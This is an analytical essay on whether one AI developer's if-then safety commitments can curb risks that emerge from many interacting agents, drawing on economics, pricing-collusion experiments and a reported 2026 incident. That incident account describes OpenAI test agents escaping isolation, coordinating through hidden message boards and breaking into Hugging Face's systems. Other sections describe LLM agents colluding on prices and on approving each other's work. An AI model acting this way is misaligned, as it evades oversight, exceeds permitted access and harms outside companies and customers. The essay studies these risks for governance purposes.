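# Collective action failure when risks from interacting AI agents cross a trigger

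## If-then commitments and risks that arise between agents

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a stated sign of danger appears, a stated protective step will follow, including a pause if needed. Since 2023, several companies that train large AI models have organised their safety policies around such promises. Typically, a company promises that if tests show one of its own models can do something dangerous, it will add safeguards, or stop until it has them. But AI systems have begun to act on their owners' behalf and to deal with other companies' systems, and some harms come out of those dealings. It is an open question whether one company's promise can do much about such harms, and there is a fairly simple argument that it sometimes cannot.

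### The weapons-adviser example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined the AI developer Anthropic. He worked through an example in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published in September 2024. His example was a future model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to use it. A model that could coach a novice would remove the protection that this scarcity provides.

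Karnofsky calls the "if" a tripwire, meaning a capability that triggers the promise when it appears. In this case it is the ability to interactively guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

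The "then" requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A developer that cannot do this must not deploy or even keep the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to build the weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and can act when the results suggest that the capability is near.

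Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them never can back the same promise, since it costs little until the trigger fires. (A trigger is the observable condition in the "if" part of any such commitment; Karnofsky's tripwires are triggers that consist of a capability.)

Developers built their safety frameworks on if-then commitments. These published policies contain the commitments and the procedures around them. By 2024 OpenAI had promised to deploy only models whose risk it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause deployment and development as needed. If-then commitments are still a key part of such frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of edits to these documents, records that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment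 in February 2026.

Karnofsky doubted that voluntary promises would restrain companies once a lot of money was at stake, and he thought even regulation might prove too hard to enforce everywhere. In that case, responsible developers would keep their promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. As a stopgap, he suggested an escape clause that frees a developer from its promise if a rival that has made no such promise comes close to building a more capable model. He thought regulation would be necessary in the long run, and probably international coordination too.

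He also considered if-then commitments a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, where noticing problems and reacting to them may work better than committing in advance. Some failures between agents seem to build up this way, but others could unfold in minutes, and preparing a response in advance looks more attractive for those.

### From one model to many agents

A few months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion and one concerns the automation of AI research. All six are capabilities that a single model might have. He also wanted each tripwire to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through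 a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A developer can run such a test on its own model before release. This approach does not suit a harm that requires other companies' agents, because the developer has only its own.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent as a language model plus software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through a tool and observe the result. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents. Several organisations may bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no one has authority over the whole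 system. When no single organisation controls all the agents, at least three roles are separate. The *developer* trains a model, the *deployer* runs an agent built on it, and the *operator*, if there is one, runs the marketplace, registry or payment system where agents meet.

Emergent behaviour makes such systems awkward for safety policy, because five agents can each pass their owners' tests and still do badly together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the term for system behaviour that arises from the interaction of the parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts alone.

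*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of how this can happen. It distinguishes three failure modes: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that belong only to the group), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Network effects include the spread of errors, which Hammond and colleagues tested in a small experiment. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and checked after each round how well the model could still answer factual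 questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Because one model did all the rewriting, the experiment shows how errors build up along a chain but gives little evidence about traffic between companies.

A safety framework could in principle cover such risks with an *interaction-level trigger*, which is a condition on what many agents do together, such as a spreading failure or coordinated prices, rather than on what one model can do. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantity that such a trigger could use. Contagion velocity is the time an error takes to reach half the agents, so a smaller number means a faster spread, despite the name. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later.

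### Five firms in one marketplace

In a hypothetical example, five firms, A to E, use agents to buy supplies in the same online marketplace. For simplicity, each firm trains its own model and runs the agents built on it, so each is both developer and deployer. A separate company operates the marketplace. The agents treat one another's bids as evidence of what goods are worth.

An agent at firm C mistakes a price per box for a price per item and bids accordingly. Agents at A and D take the bid as news about the market and adjust their own bids, and agents at B and E follow them. Apart from C's error, every agent is doing roughly what its owner designed it to do. A marketplace monitor fires if an error reaches half of all the agents within an hour. In its safety framework, firm A promises to pause its purchasing agents when the monitor fires.

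The monitor fires and A keeps its word. The wrong price is still passing between B, C, D and E.

The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, and that those with customer-facing agents tightly restrict them. In the closest existing cases, only one side uses an agent. Pactum, for example, supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers' side is still human.

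### The argument

The case against relying on firm A's promise has four premises.

1. A commitment lowers risk only if the party it binds controls a response that lowers the risk.
2. For some risks that arise between agents, no single firm controls such a response.
3. Firms that could succeed together have reasons not to act.
4. Nobody has the duty or the power to act in their place or to make them act.

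Therefore, adding an interaction-level trigger to one firm's safety framework can leave the risk unchanged when the trigger fires.

Premises 1 and 2 concern a *unilateral response*, a step that one firm takes alone. If they hold, A's pause achieves nothing by itself in the cases that premise 2 describes. That would matter little if A's pause reliably led the other four firms to pause too, or if an outside body intervened. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to rule out these two possibilities. The argument therefore needs all four premises, and one good counterexample to premise 3 or 4 would show that the trigger can still work in that setting. The conclusion is only that triggers can fail, so some triggers may work.

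People dispute every one of the premises, or at least its reach.

Karnofsky himself gives grounds for doubting the first. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a February 2026 post on Anthropic's revised framework, he wrote that unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea, and that these policies are instead valuable because they push a company to prepare, try out practices that regulators may later require, and help build common knowledge about the risks. He believes, for example, that Anthropic's models resist certain jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules) better than they would have without the policy. This is an insider's judgement with no comparison group, but the mechanism is plausible and might carry over. Firm A might build better logs and a faster off-switch because of its trigger, whatever the pause achieves. But Karnofsky also found that such pressure works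 best when the target is ambitious *and achievable*, and it is unclear what achievable target A could set for a cascade that runs mostly through other firms' agents.

The second premise has the most explicit support. Reid and colleagues warn of failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for system-level interventions against compounding failures, which it says no single party can carry out alone. Bisconti and colleagues go further, arguing that past a certain point, correcting individual agents no longer restores the system. These are expert judgements and theory, not measurements of how much one firm's withdrawal would help.

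Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar underlying models to power many agents. They raise this as a danger because the agents would share the same flaws, but it could also allow one developer to reduce the risk alone. If B, C, D and E had all built their agents on A's model, A could repair or withdraw the model that all five depend on. A deployer also has some defences of its own, such as filtering what its agents read and limiting what they may do. These might slow a cascade even if nobody else adopts them.

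On the third premise, Hammond and colleagues argue that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which each party acting in its own interest leaves all of them worse off, and that private companies will therefore do too little about them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to free-riding, in which a party benefits from a protection but leaves others to provide it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave a related reason for its 2026 revision, namely that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

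Karnofsky accepts that slowing down alone is a bad idea, but he rejects the usual explanation that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each is tempted to cheat. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, the third premise may be true for a reason that mutual reassurance cannot fix. However, his remarks concern the race to build powerful models, and a marketplace may be different. All five purchasing firms lose money on a wrong price, so each has some reason to stop, whereas firms whose pricing agents have drifted into collusion have no such reason because they profit from it.

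The fourth premise seems stronger as a claim about legal responsibility than as a claim about who could physically stop the cascade. Hammond and colleagues note that it will often be unclear who, if anyone, is liable for harm from a single agent, and that dividing responsibility among several agents adds a further difficulty. But the marketplace has an operator, and Reid and colleagues write that an operator could monitor the whole population of agents, slow their transactions, and install circuit breakers, which are automatic halts like those used by stock exchanges. An operator that can suspend all five firms' agents at once has the power that A lacks. Reid and colleagues describe possible controls but make no policy recommendations, so they leave open whether the operator has a duty to act. They also write that if agents on the open internet began copying themselves and evading shutdown,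 no party could enforce a halt across the whole environment.

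## When one firm's response lowers the risk and when it does not

Firm A's pause achieved nothing in the marketplace example because the wrong price kept circulating among the other four firms. In a different example, one firm's pause could be enough. The difference is in how the risk depends on which firms are still active, and a small model makes this precise.

Let *R(S)* be the probability of serious harm, over a year say, when the set *S* of firms keeps its agents running. A firm's *unilateral effect* is the fall in total risk when it withdraws its agents and the others do not:

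unilateral effect of firm *i* = *R*(all firms) − *R*(all firms except *i*)

Premise 2 then claims both that any firm withdrawing alone would have almost no effect on the harm and that the harm would disappear if all the firms withdrew.

### Five equal firms

Suppose five firms run equal numbers of agents, the risk starts at 10%, and (for now) nobody takes over the work of a firm that withdraws. The table gives the remaining risk after each number of withdrawals, for four kinds of harm.

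| Kind of harm | None | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Threshold at half of all agents | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All firms needed | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one firm suffices | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the additive case each firm contributes two percentage points of risk. Leaks of customer data might work roughly like this if each firm's agents have a separate chance of leaking something. Separate chances add up only approximately. If each firm had a 2.1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%, and it would fall to 8.1% if one firm withdrew its agents. Premise 2 is false here, since A does a fifth of the pausing and produces a fifth of the benefit. With a hundred equal firms, one firm's pause would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage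 point, which is admittedly close to zero. But it would still lower the risk by as much per agent as before, so the small effect is no reason to call the pause useless.

In the threshold case, by contrast, one firm's pause may not lower the risk. Reid and colleagues describe energy-trading agents that each draw on the same transmission line and together exceed what it can carry. Suppose the line can fail only while at least half of all the agents are active. The first firm's pause leaves 80% of them active and the second leaves 60%, so neither lowers the risk. The third leaves 40% and ends the risk. A's pause therefore has no effect by itself, but it ends the risk if exactly two other firms have already paused. A is then a *pivotal firm*, meaning that its response alone decides the outcome, given what the others do.

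Some harms can occur only if every firm takes part. Reid and colleagues relay a warning from Tomašev and colleagues that specialised agents might jointly acquire a dangerous capability that none of them has alone. If each firm's agents supplied a step that no other firm's could, any one of the five firms could end the risk by leaving. Much the same is true of two pricing algorithms that together keep a price high.

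For the last row, suppose all five firms hold the same list of card numbers and their agents all use the same online tool. There is a 10% chance that an attacker plants an instruction in the tool that makes every agent using it publish the list. A single agent can expose the whole list, so the first four withdrawals do not lower the risk.

This resembles the additive example because any firm can cause a leak in both. In the additive example the firms fail separately, but here their failures are correlated, because the same instruction works on all of them or on none. If agents built on similar models share flaws, as Hammond and colleagues expect, some risks that look additive will behave more like the last row. Pausing alone would then lower the risk by less than a firm's own safety tests would suggest.

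### How the cases relate to public goods

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) asked how individual contributions combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. The usual assumption was that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer considered two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it.

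Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to the probability that a shared computer system works, which is close to the use of *R(S)* here. Varian gives the example of a city whose safety might depend on the total effort of the people building its wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

These rules apply to the five firms if we treat safety as the public good and a firm's withdrawal as a contribution to it. A harm that *any one* firm can cause is then a weakest-link problem, because a single active firm can cause it even if the others withdraw. A harm that needs *all* the firms is a best-shot problem, because one withdrawal protects everyone. The threshold case lies between these two. Varian notes that many systems mix the rules, and agent markets probably do too.

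Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision comes closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and falls further short under the best-shot rule. This weakens the direct inference from premise 2 to the failure of commitments. A lone pause is useless in a weakest-link problem, but a firm that expects the other four to pause knows that its own pause is decisive. Whether firms would act on that knowledge depends on their incentives, which *R(S)* leaves out.

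### Does a tipping point make a lone pause useless?

Hammond and colleagues give some reason to expect thresholds. They describe phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly alters how a whole system behaves. But they acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied such dynamics in small, abstract games with simple AI systems.

Even where a threshold exists, the flat stretch in the second row of the table may be too pessimistic. In the wrong-price example, suppose that each agent that adopts the price passes it on to an average of two others, picked at random from the market. An error can spread widely only while this average is above one. One withdrawal lowers it to 1.6, a second to 1.2 and a third to 0.8, at which point errors die out. The threshold is therefore crossed at the third withdrawal, as in the table.

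But the standard model of an epidemic also gives the size of the outbreak. If *k* is the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the error, then the share *z* of active agents that a large outbreak eventually reaches satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*kz*)

A large outbreak would reach about 80% of the original number of agents with every firm active, 51% after one firm withdraws and 19% after two withdraw. Slightly more than half of the reduction from the first withdrawal occurs because A's own agents are no longer there to catch the error. The rest occurs because fewer of the other four firms' agents catch it.

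Premise 2 is therefore less secure for cascades than a tipping point might suggest. It holds if the damage is all-or-nothing, as with a power line that either trips or stays in service. If the damage grows with every agent that adopts the wrong price, A's pause reduces the damage even though it cannot stop the outbreak. *R(S)* does not capture this benefit because it measures only the probability of a serious harm, not its size.

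These figures assume that A withdraws before the error appears, but the monitor in the marketplace example fires only once the error has reached half of the agents. By then A would have lost much of the benefit of withdrawing. The figures also assume that agents mix at random. Agents in a real market would not, and a firm whose agents deal with everyone could affect the risk far more than another firm of the same size.

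### When the work moves to rivals

So far, a paused firm's work has simply stopped. In practice some of it may move to competitors, which is called *substitution*.

In the additive case, A's withdrawal removes a fifth of all activity. If half of that activity moves to the other four firms, total activity falls only to 90% of its old level and the risk only to 9%. If all of it moves, the risk stays at 10%, and premise 2 holds for this harm, though it had looked plainly false.

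The result can be worse still if A's rivals are less careful. Suppose A accounts for a fifth of the activity but only one of the ten percentage points of risk. If its rivals absorb all of A's work and handle it as riskily as their own, the total risk rises to 11.25%.

Substitution also changes the threshold case. Three withdrawals were enough when the withdrawn firms' work disappeared. If half of it moves to the remaining firms, activity is still 70% of the original level after three withdrawals and 60% after four. All five firms would then have to pause, which makes this a weakest-link problem. The calculation assumes that one remaining firm could triple its workload. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, suggests that capacity constraints may limit how much of the market any one model provider can capture.

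Economists use diversion ratios to measure how much work would move from one firm to another, and Fradkin offers some of the first evidence on them for language models. The data cover January to April 2025 and come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell, but usage of competing companies' models showed no obvious change. Two new Google models gained users quickly without an obvious loss to anyone else.

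This is only weak evidence that models from different companies are fairly poor substitutes when one is withdrawn, because it shows how users respond to a launch. Someone who likes Claude can ignore a new competitor, but has to do something if Claude stops working. OpenRouter lets developers name fallback models in advance.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with more OpenRouter data and with firm-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. This means that many firms have tried an alternative but few depend on one. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point during 2025, which suggests that large shifts within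 months are normal. A pause of an hour would probably displace little work, except where the fallback is automatic, while a pause of several months could displace most of it. These are guesses from indirect evidence, and purchasing agents may behave differently from OpenRouter's customers, who lean towards programming and role-play apps.

Substitution can happen without customers switching. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that draw water from a shared reservoir, where other firms can take whatever one firm leaves. They argue that a firm that holds back is quickly "out-extracted by counterparties that do not". They cite Piatti and colleagues, who simulated groups of language models sharing a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Given neutral instructions, the groups exhausted the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulations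 show that such groups can ruin a shared resource, but they do not directly test what happens when one member holds back.

### When premise 2 holds

Firms are rarely equal in size. In the threshold case, a supplier behind 60% of the agents is pivotal alone, because its withdrawal leaves 40% of them active, which is below half. But if other suppliers take over half of its work, 70% of the activity continues and the harm remains possible. The supplier stays pivotal only if others take over less than a sixth of its work.

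Suppose a firm accounts for a share *s* of all activity, and rivals take over a fraction *d* of the work it gives up by pausing. The pause then removes a fraction *s*(1 − *d*) of total activity. In the additive case, this lowers the risk by the same fraction. In a threshold case, where the harm needs at least a share *T* of the original activity, the pause ends the risk if *s*(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *T*, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

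Within this model, then, premise 2 holds in two situations:

- The harm has a threshold, and no firm's net withdrawal is large enough to bring activity below it.
- The harm grows with activity, but rivals replace nearly all the work of any firm that pauses.

One firm's response can lower the risk when the harm is additive and most of the work the firm gives up disappears, when the harm requires something only that firm can supply, or when that firm is large enough to cross the threshold alone. It can also lower the risk in a market of small firms that is just above its threshold. If the transmission line could fail only with at least 90% of the agents active, any one of the five equal firms could prevent the failure by pausing its agents.

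### Reach over other firms' agents

Much of the evidence for premise 2 is about whether one firm can control what other firms' agents do, which is a slightly different question. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, classify multi-agent systems into three tiers that mainly concern this kind of control.

Reid and colleagues call the tiers *singular governance* (one organisation governs all the agents), *federated governance* (several organisations share rules) and *open environments* (no common authority exists). In the federated tier, each organisation controls its own agents, while an agreement and common infrastructure govern what passes between them. The researchers compare this to an international flight, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. In open environments, a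 failure may spread through several marketplaces and tool registries, and no single operator can halt it.

The weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents determines the tier. A company can therefore leave the first tier without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system includes an agent the company does not govern.

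Premise 2 is false under singular governance, at least if the organisation can switch its agents off in time, because one organisation makes up the whole set *S*. The premise can also be false in the other two tiers, because a firm with no reach over its rivals can still end a harm that needs its participation. Some reach over rivals may not be enough to lower the risk. If A could switch off B's agents as well as its own in the threshold case, 60% of the agents would remain active and the risk would still be 10%.

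Reid and colleagues warn of failures beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls, but this does not by itself show that one firm's withdrawal would be useless. That also depends on how the harm varies with activity and where the displaced work goes. Their reservoir example supports premise 2 better, because it concerns what happens to the total when one firm holds back.

### The power of a shared supplier

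The most serious objection to premise 2 is that the model may include the wrong firms. Fifty deployers might each be unable to lower the risk by acting alone, while the developer behind most of their agents could. Hammond and colleagues call widely used AI models critical nodes, and note that one developer's update could inadvertently disconnect a vast number of downstream agents. A developer could also disconnect them deliberately to stop a cascade.

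One developer can lower the risk alone if it supplies enough of the agents and can act on all of them quickly. Its best response would usually be to fix the model rather than withdraw it. Withdrawal gives customers a reason to switch to another developer's agents, which can cancel the benefit, whereas a fix keeps the existing agents running. But finding a fix takes time, and a fast cascade may not allow for it.

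If the only option is to withdraw the model, the risk may remain because the replacement models may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues (cited by Reid and colleagues) evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Moving the purchasing agents to a different developer's model might therefore bring back some of the errors the withdrawal was meant to remove.

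A developer also has much less power over a model after publishing its weights. Demirer and colleagues note that customers can get closed models only through arrangements with their creators, whereas any company with enough computing capacity can download an open model and sell access to it. In late 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten providers. The creator of such a model can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone stop running the old one. Open models consistently accounted for less than 30% of OpenRouter's usage in that study, so this loss of control affected a minority of usage there.

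It may also be hard to tell which developer, if any, is pivotal. The lead on OpenRouter changes often, which suggests that a developer could be pivotal in spring but not by autumn. According to Reid and colleagues, a deployer cannot see which models its counterparties use unless the shared rules require disclosure. A marketplace operator that required disclosure could work out in advance whether any one developer supplied enough of the agents to stop a cascade alone.

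## Two tests: pricing algorithms and a group of agents run by one firm

The best real-world evidence on premise 2 comes from pricing software and from a July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Neither supports the premise much. In the pricing cases, a single seller can often reduce the harm substantially but profits from it, and in the OpenAI case, one company ran all the agents.

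### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, so both competitors' software and economists can follow them closely. Pricing software that learns from such data became widely available in Germany in 2017. It is simpler than a language-model agent, since it only sets prices, but it raises the same question of what one firm can do alone. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost to the station.

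Nobody had a list of the stations that used the pricing software, so the team inferred adoption from behaviour, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a shorter article with the same title. They looked for abrupt changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

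Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. It estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and only at stations with local competitors.

In a 2020 working paper from the same project, Assad reported separate figures for markets with exactly two stations. Margins did not change when one of the two adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. In the later version, which groups two-station and three-station markets together, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted the software, and again did not rise where only some had.

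If margins rise only when both stations use the software, the harm requires all the firms. Premise 2 is then false for both stations, because either could bring margins down by switching off its own software. Neither is willing to, since both profit from leaving it on, and this makes the case a problem for premise 3.

The evidence is incomplete because the team saw stations adopt the software but not give it up, and prices might stay high for a while after one station stopped using it. The link to coordination is also indirect. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices less rewarding. But Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The team also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same product.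 If they had, its supplier could probably have ended the effect too.

### Changing one language-model seller

In laboratory experiments with language-model agents, researchers can change one seller and measure the effect on the price. Fish and colleagues had already shown that such agents can settle on high prices without communicating or being told to coordinate. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether this still happens when the sellers differ, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

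The researchers ran a repeated pricing game between two copies of an open DeepSeek model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price. A monopolist would have charged about $1.92. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled at $1.80. They then kept one of these patient agents and changed the other.

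| Second seller | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, also patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Smaller model, also patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Same model, told to value only immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Same model, without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Simple trial-and-error algorithm, still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Simple trial-and-error algorithm, no longer learning | $1.51 | 2% |

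Every change to one seller except the switch to a smaller model removed at least half of the price increase. In the last two rows, prices never settled, so the figures are the lower of the two sellers' final prices. Changing one seller had less effect with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when one could not see its rival's prices. A change by one firm therefore reduced the harm in these two-seller markets, but often left much of it in place.

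How a deployer sets up its agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents which chose a price every round from the full price history could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised their probabilities of charging each price, drifted towards competitive prices. But a market with one agent of each kind did not reliably become competitive. The agent using the full history could keep returning to a high price while the other profited by charging slightly less, and both prices could stay above cost.

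### Larger markets

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek as the sellers in four-seller markets. The 11 combinations had one model playing all four sellers, two models playing two sellers each, or all four models playing one each. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce coordination. Sellers captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit in all-Claude markets and 72% in all-Gemini markets, but 92% in markets with two of each. When two of the four sellers used OpenAI's model, prices settled in only 6 of 60 runs, compared with 50 of 60 in the other two-model markets. Unsettled prices could still be high, averaging about the monopoly price when the other two sellers used Gemini. The market with four different models, however, was significantly less collusive than the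 average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level.

Lee always changed at least two seats, so the experiment does not show what one firm could achieve alone, but its demand formula allows a rough calculation. If three sellers hold the monopoly price of $2.05 and the fourth drops to $1.50, the fourth makes about three-quarters of all sales, so most buyers pay much less even if no other seller reacts. Substitution weakened a lone pause in the earlier examples, but here it strengthens a lone response because customers move to the firm that has stopped overcharging.

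The firm that cuts its price also earns about 70% more than before until its rivals respond. If they follow it down to the competitive price, every seller earns about 60% less than at the start. A firm that expects this has a reason to keep its price high, so whether it cuts is again a matter of willingness.

All this assumes the firm keeps selling. If "pausing" its pricing agent meant leaving the market, prices might rise. Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers settled at $2.00 and four at $1.63, although they set up these markets separately and no seller left midway. They conclude that adding sellers breaks up coordination, but they compared every market with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47. Lee, using the same demand settings, puts the competitive price for four sellers at $1.33. On that basis, the four-seller price was still 23% above the competitive level, about the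 same margin as with two sellers.

### Replacing an agent after collusion has begun

The pricing experiments fix the sellers at the start, whereas a firm with a trigger would step in after coordination had formed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied such a change directly, using a different task. Two agents checked each other's coding work. A rule let them approve it only after seeing a complete log of the other's checks, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. The rule therefore required them to reject the work, although approving it usually earned a reward.

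After a pair had twice broken the rule by approving each other's work, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one with no memory of earlier rounds. If the reward had also stopped, the new agent always rejected its partner's work, and the collusion ended. If the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the runs with GPT-6-Luna, in 13 of 15 with a Gemini model and in all 15 with a DeepSeek model. For two of the three models, collusion returned more often than it formed between two fresh agents, which happened in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 for Gemini.

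Here too, either party could prevent the harm by refusing, but it had to keep refusing even though the reward favored going along. If this carries over to firms, a firm that responds to a trigger by replacing its agent, then lets the new one learn from the same profits, may soon see the same harm again. It would do better to change what the agent is rewarded for or limit what it may do. Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but it gave no usable test because fresh agents did not price competitively either.

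### The Hugging Face incident

The second test involves many agents but only one firm. In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service and reached the internet. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the hacking test. They also broke into an application on another cloud platform and parts of OpenAI's own network.

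The agents shared discoveries, divided up work and took on one another's goals, and OpenAI believes this made them far more capable than any of them would have been alone. One agent that had doubts about attacking an outside company went ahead after another agent told it to, while others refused to take part. Most of the discussion was about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that agents turned to the group when they were stuck. A test of a single agent could easily have missed these interactions.

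OpenAI had several chances to stop it. One of its teams noticed an agent using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and restarted the evaluations. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until 19 July, 22 days after the June alert.

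Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But Hugging Face could not switch the agents off, and they were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

In the model's terms, OpenAI was the only firm, so its unilateral effect was the entire risk. It failed to act in time because the people responding did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

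Much of the harm fell on a company that had no part in the tests. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it can weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. OpenAI still had its own reasons to stop, since its agents also read 956 secrets stored on its systems, according to Axios. A single firm can create an externality, but a collective action problem needs several firms whose choices depend on one another.

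### The pauses of August 2026

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

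When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small if-then commitment that OpenAI can carry out alone.

The pauses had a second cause, which makes them harder to interpret. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically",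 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A capability of one model therefore set off the trigger, not something agents had done together. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its own work for weeks at considerable cost, but weaker evidence that it would have done so in response to an interaction-level trigger.

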